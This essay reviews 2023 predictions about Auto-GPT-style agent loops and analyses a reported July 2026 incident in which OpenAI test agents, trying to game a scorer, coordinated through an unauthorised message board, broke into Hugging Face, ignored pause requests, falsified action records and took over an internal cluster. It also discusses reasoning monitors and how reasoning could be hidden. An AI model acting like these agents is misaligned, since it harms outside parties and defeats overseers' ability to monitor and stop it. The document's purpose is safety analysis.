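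How far the failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a capable model was to fail in a crude loop. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that GPT-4 could become generally intelligent in some loop, and $F$ the failure of the first loops. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F \mid H)\,P(H) + P(F \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

Suppose somebody initially gives $H$ a 30% probability and is certain that the first loops would fail if $H$ were false. If a capable model had only a 10% chance of failing in a crude loop, the failure lowers the probability of $H$ to about 4%. If it had a 90% chance of failing, the probability of $H$ falls only to about 28%.

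Several replies in effect supported the higher figure. Herd objected that two weeks of failure did not show that something would never work. He suggested that if an agent went in circles, the program could ask the model whether its recent goals looked repetitive and choose the next step based on the answer. The commenter who had tried both programs thought human correction was what they lacked, and admitted having underestimated how much an ordinary chat depends on it.

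A third commenter had used ChatGPT to run games of Dungeons & Dragons, which require the model to keep track of a long story. With no memory system, the model forgot earlier events. Starting a new conversation with a summary worked much better, but lost detail all at once. Having a second model prune the record after every exchange was smoother. The model running the game stayed the same throughout, and the player could tell within minutes when a design was bad. Auto-GPT's developers had no such quick feedback, and the commenter suspected that the long passages its memory system added to the prompt made it more erratic.

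Later experiments support both sides on different points. BabyAGI's loop had no way to stop when the work was done, so even a capable model could fail because of a crude loop, as the replies had argued. But stronger models now do difficult programming work in very simple loops, as the sceptic expected a capable model to. The sceptic also thought GPT-4 was failing in the same way GPT-3 or GPT-2 would have. This looks wrong, since GPT-4 completed far more household games in Auto-GPT than GPT-3.5 did.

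### How the predictions turned out

Some of the predictions had deadlines, while others were only claims about what would or wouldn't work.

| Prediction in April 2023 | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loops will very likely "dramatically enhance" the model's effective intelligence | Herd | Partly right. Auto-GPT added almost nothing on GAIA, but Voyager's scaffold helped greatly in Minecraft |
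| The internet will be full of language-model agents within a year | Herd | Too early. OpenClaw, Auto-GPT's closest successor, spread in 2026 |
| Within 18 months, everyone will see that "GPT-N is not an agent" is no comfort | A commenter | Right about the direction, but hardly clear to everyone by October 2024 |
| A model trained for the loop will work much better in it | A commenter | Right |
| Tinkering with Auto-GPT will not make GPT-4 a general intelligence | The sceptic | Right so far |
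| A model will be transformative with a minimal loop or not at all | The sceptic | Unsettled. Simple loops now do a great deal, but some scaffolds still make a large difference |

Words such as "dramatically" and "full" are vague, but two forecasts from a related discussion that summer included numbers. One person thought it more than 50% likely that GPT-4 with proper scaffolding would be enough for roughly human-level general intelligence. Another gave a 5% to 25% chance that better scaffolds would lead to general intelligence, either directly or through a system that improved itself. Neither set a date, and few people still build scaffolds for GPT-4, but after three years without a success, the first forecast looks much too confident.

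Herd later conceded that progress had been slower than he expected. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed until companies trained them to do it, and agents read web pages poorly until models could process images. His list of what an agent needed was fairly good, but he had expected more of it to come from the self-prompting loop and less from training.

The sceptical commenter was right about GPT-4, but partly for a doubtful reason. They believed that a model's real thinking happened in its layers and that the English text it produced was a much weaker kind of thinking. Models have since improved a great deal through training to write out long reasoning, so the text can contribute more to their thinking than the commenter allowed. The commenter had joked about being proved wrong by a simple idea like "let's think step-by-step". Written reasoning did turn out to be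 very important, but these gains required changing the models' weights, not just adding a line to Auto-GPT's prompt.

### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Some people thought in 2023 that general intelligence had already arrived. One commenter under Herd's post described an agent that used GPT-4 to search the internet, run code and control a robotic chemistry laboratory, and judged it about as good at research as a competent high school student or first-year undergraduate. Someone replied, agreeing that general intelligence had arrived "by the standard meaning of those terms" and proposing a new name for AI that could easily kill everyone. By this definition, a system needs useful ability across many fields but doesn't need to match an expert in any of them.

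Aguilera Briones tested the more recent version of the claim, that a system is generally intelligent if it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Since then, agents have ported large programs and mastered unfamiliar games, which strengthens the evidence for the claim. But the definition is generous, since an agent can meet it and still be unable to learn a job over several months or notice that a research project needs a different approach.

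Yann LeCun applies a different standard. Besides his argument about accumulating errors, he holds that intelligence requires a model of the physical world that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions, and that learning to predict text is not a route to it. He would expect mistakes like that of the agent in Stockholm, which ordered eggs for a café with no stove. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder for him to explain, since a player who has to discover a game's rules must learn to predict what each action will do, although those games are far simpler than a kitchen.

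Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and should be combined with software that follows explicit rules. A language model in a scaffold with a compiler and a test suite could count as such a combination. The success of coding agents therefore fits his view that a system needs both, but it weakens the case for doubting how much a language model can contribute.

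None of these definitions measures how dangerous a system is. A program that fails Chollet's or LeCun's test could still break into a computer, and a program with no access to anything important could be harmless even if it passes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. On each task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

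The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

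| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent sets up the message board |
| 10 | Agents find working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet |
| 11 | They gain control of some of the company's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 13–19 | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alarm |
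| 20 | OpenAI connects the activity with the attack on Hugging Face |

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags. But they believed the test would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI had not included that check, so days of work, including the break-in, gained them nothing on the test. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In these accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

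BabyAGI's scaffold supplied its list of tasks, but these agents organised the work themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication typically began when an agent left a note as external memory and others noticed it. The agents had in effect created a shared memory, although the scaffold was supposed to keep them apart.

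The agents interfered with each other's work, ignored requests to pause and had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for that. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But 533 agents had already been active on the board for some time when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined it.

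Herd had warned in 2023 that an agent could lose track of its original goal while pursuing subgoals, and something close to that happened here. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task had been an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some agents stopped focusing on their own tasks and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

Both the model and the scaffold contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. The agents that drove the incident also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure on the same kind of task, and found that ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could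 reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Almost no scaffold has had so large a proportional effect on ability, but this reduction would not make a very large experiment safe. If 10% of runs compromised infrastructure and a better scaffold reduced this to 0.1%, then 10,000 runs would still include about ten that did, and any one of them could leave messages for the others.

The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI and is the most the rate can fall, not an average. The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and could not run the main model. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI confined the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging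 Face* (2026) also notes the narrow window. It excluded both the training that produced the behaviour and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, so the explanation that the behaviour came from training rests on the company's account.

### Whether anyone could run a dangerous agent cheaply

Herd's first worry was that anybody could start an agent and give it a harmful goal. ChaosGPT had just shown how little effort this took, and one commenter imagined a person setting up a much stronger version in ten minutes. A basic loop does need only a few lines of code, and an agent can help improve it.

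Most people, however, reach the strongest models through a company's servers. The company can cut off that access, which it can't do with a model people have downloaded. A commenter under Herd's post argued that agents built on hosted models were therefore less likely to cause an unrecoverable disaster. It might even be fortunate if the first serious accident involved such an agent, because people could stop it and governments would take the danger more seriously.

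The July incident supports only part of this argument. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could stop the agents once it understood what was happening, but the alarm came 11 days after the message board started. An internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who later handled security did not realise what it meant. Cutting off access is a useful protection, but much less so when nobody has noticed the agent.

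Cost is a more serious objection to Herd's worry. The attack grew out of tests with tens of thousands of agents and very long reasoning, which few hobbyists could afford. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls just to investigate it. An ordinary customer would also have used a model with more safeguards. But a given level of ability tends to become cheaper to run, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If that happens, cost and the company's control will both offer less protection.

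The agent doesn't need a malicious owner to be dangerous, either. A commenter in 2023 argued that a capable agent told to bake cookies could be as dangerous as ChaosGPT, because the danger comes from how hard it pursues a goal. A reply agreed, and added that an agent that decided to destroy humanity as a step towards some other goal would illustrate the danger even more vividly. The agents in July had a legitimate goal in a controlled test, and they attacked an outside company to get a better score. That is evidence for the commenter's concern, though their assignment already involved breaking into software, so the attack was less surprising than it would have been from an agent told to bake cookies.

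### Abilities that appear after a model's release

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the phrase "agent overhang" in *On AutoGPT*, another response from April 2023. An overhang exists if a released model has abilities nobody can use until somebody builds a better scaffold. He said he was highly uncertain about where such improvements would stop. Herd expected dangerous agents to improve with every advance in either the model or the program around it.

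This would cause problems for rules based on how much computation developers use in training. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least $C$ operations, and a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of $k$ on some dangerous task. A model trained with only

$$C_{\text{exempt}} = \frac{C}{k}$$

could then perform that task as well as one at the threshold. With $k = 5$, it would need a fifth of the computation and the rule would not apply to it. Tests before release have a similar weakness, because a model that fails a dangerous task in the testers' scaffold may succeed in one that somebody builds a year later.

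Among good general-purpose scaffolds, however, the choice often makes little difference, so testers who use one can rule out much of the potential surprise. The danger is greater where a scaffold removes a serious handicap, such as the loss of a model's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. Testers could try several scaffolds and leave a margin for later improvements, though they would still have to guess how large it should be.

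Wijk and colleagues think the agents in the break-in reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. For example, an agent could try a risky experiment and leave the results for others to use after its own run ended. A test that kept each agent truly isolated would have missed this ability, however well it was designed. The break-in also happened during evaluation, before any release, so a rule covering only released models would not have applied in time.

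Testing only the finished product could mislead in the other direction. If a company's usual scaffold makes harmful behaviour a hundred times rarer, tests in that scaffold are weak evidence of what the same model might do in someone else's. Developers could also train a second model on the output of a scaffolded one, so that the second did the same work without the scaffold, as a commenter pointed out on returning to Herd's post seven months later.

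### Whether reasoning in English makes agents easier to control

Herd was more hopeful about oversight than about misuse. An agent's instructions and plans are in English, so a person can read them, or a second model can check every step for deception. He warned that this left some problems unsolved, including who chooses the goals and whether an agent would keep them, but he thought it made important parts of alignment much easier.

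The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turned this into an estimate. They started from a calculation by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who gave a 40% chance that building safe AGI would be much harder than building a similarly capable unsafe kind. Each of his other probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. They were 65% that some systems would meet conditions that led them to seek power, 40% that this would permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that the result would count as an existential catastrophe. Together these give

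$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents should lower this estimate by about a factor of ten, mainly by reducing the first and third figures. Lowering those two to 15% each and the second to 45% would give about 1%.

They based this on three difficulties in training AI. A reward can fail to capture what the designer wanted, as when a system rewarded for the height of a red block's underside turned the block over instead of stacking it. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, such as collecting keys for their own sake when it needs them only to open chests. The reasons for a neural network's decisions are also hard to read from its weights. They argued that a language agent avoids much of this trouble because its goal is a sentence in a file and its plans are text that follows from its stated beliefs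 and desires.

Critics pointed out within months that natural language has problems of its own. Ordinary instructions are often ambiguous. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported that Auto-GPT, when asked to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, also tried to alert the British tax authorities. Words may also affect a model in ways a reader would not expect, and researchers had already found strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. Storing a goal in a readable file makes it easy for people to inspect, but an agent with access to the file can easily change it.

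The way developers now build agents weakens the argument further. The argument is strongest when the goal comes from the file and the model has no strong tendencies of its own. Today's agents learn from rewards over whole runs, which brings back the difficulties that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. They illustrated these with a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Three years later, OpenAI used the same kind of boat race to explain how its language agents had behaved. A factor of ten therefore seems too optimistic for agents trained this way, even if readable plans still lower the risk.

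Readable reasoning helped investigators reconstruct, after the attack, the agents' goals, whom they followed and when they recognised that they were acting outside their task. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

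The record of actions was less trustworthy than the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, where the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not look at it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The reasoning may therefore have been honest partly because the agents did not expect it to count against them.

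An agent that hid its reasoning might become less capable as a result. Commenters in 2023 discussed Base64, a simple way of encoding text, and one argued that models of that time became noticeably less capable when they used it. Concealing a message inside ordinary English would be harder still, since the model would have to find the hidden message again at every step. This argument is reasonable for weaker models, but the loss of capability could shrink as models improve. Reasoning can also become hard to follow without any attempt at secrecy. The agents' messages were full of abbreviations and invented terms, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what part of an agent's reasoning meant.

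There was also too much reasoning for people to read. A reply to Herd's post had correctly predicted that oversight would involve enormous trains of thought in ordinary language and would probably require AI tools. Oversight then also depends on how reliable those tools are, which is a particular concern if the model checking the reasoning has the same weaknesses as the one that wrote it.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one. Future training could affect how much people learn from any later incident. OpenAI tries not to train models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, since that could teach them to write acceptable reasoning without changing their behaviour. It is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completes a task as well as whether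 it does. If those graders penalise what they read in the reasoning, the reasoning could become less useful as evidence.
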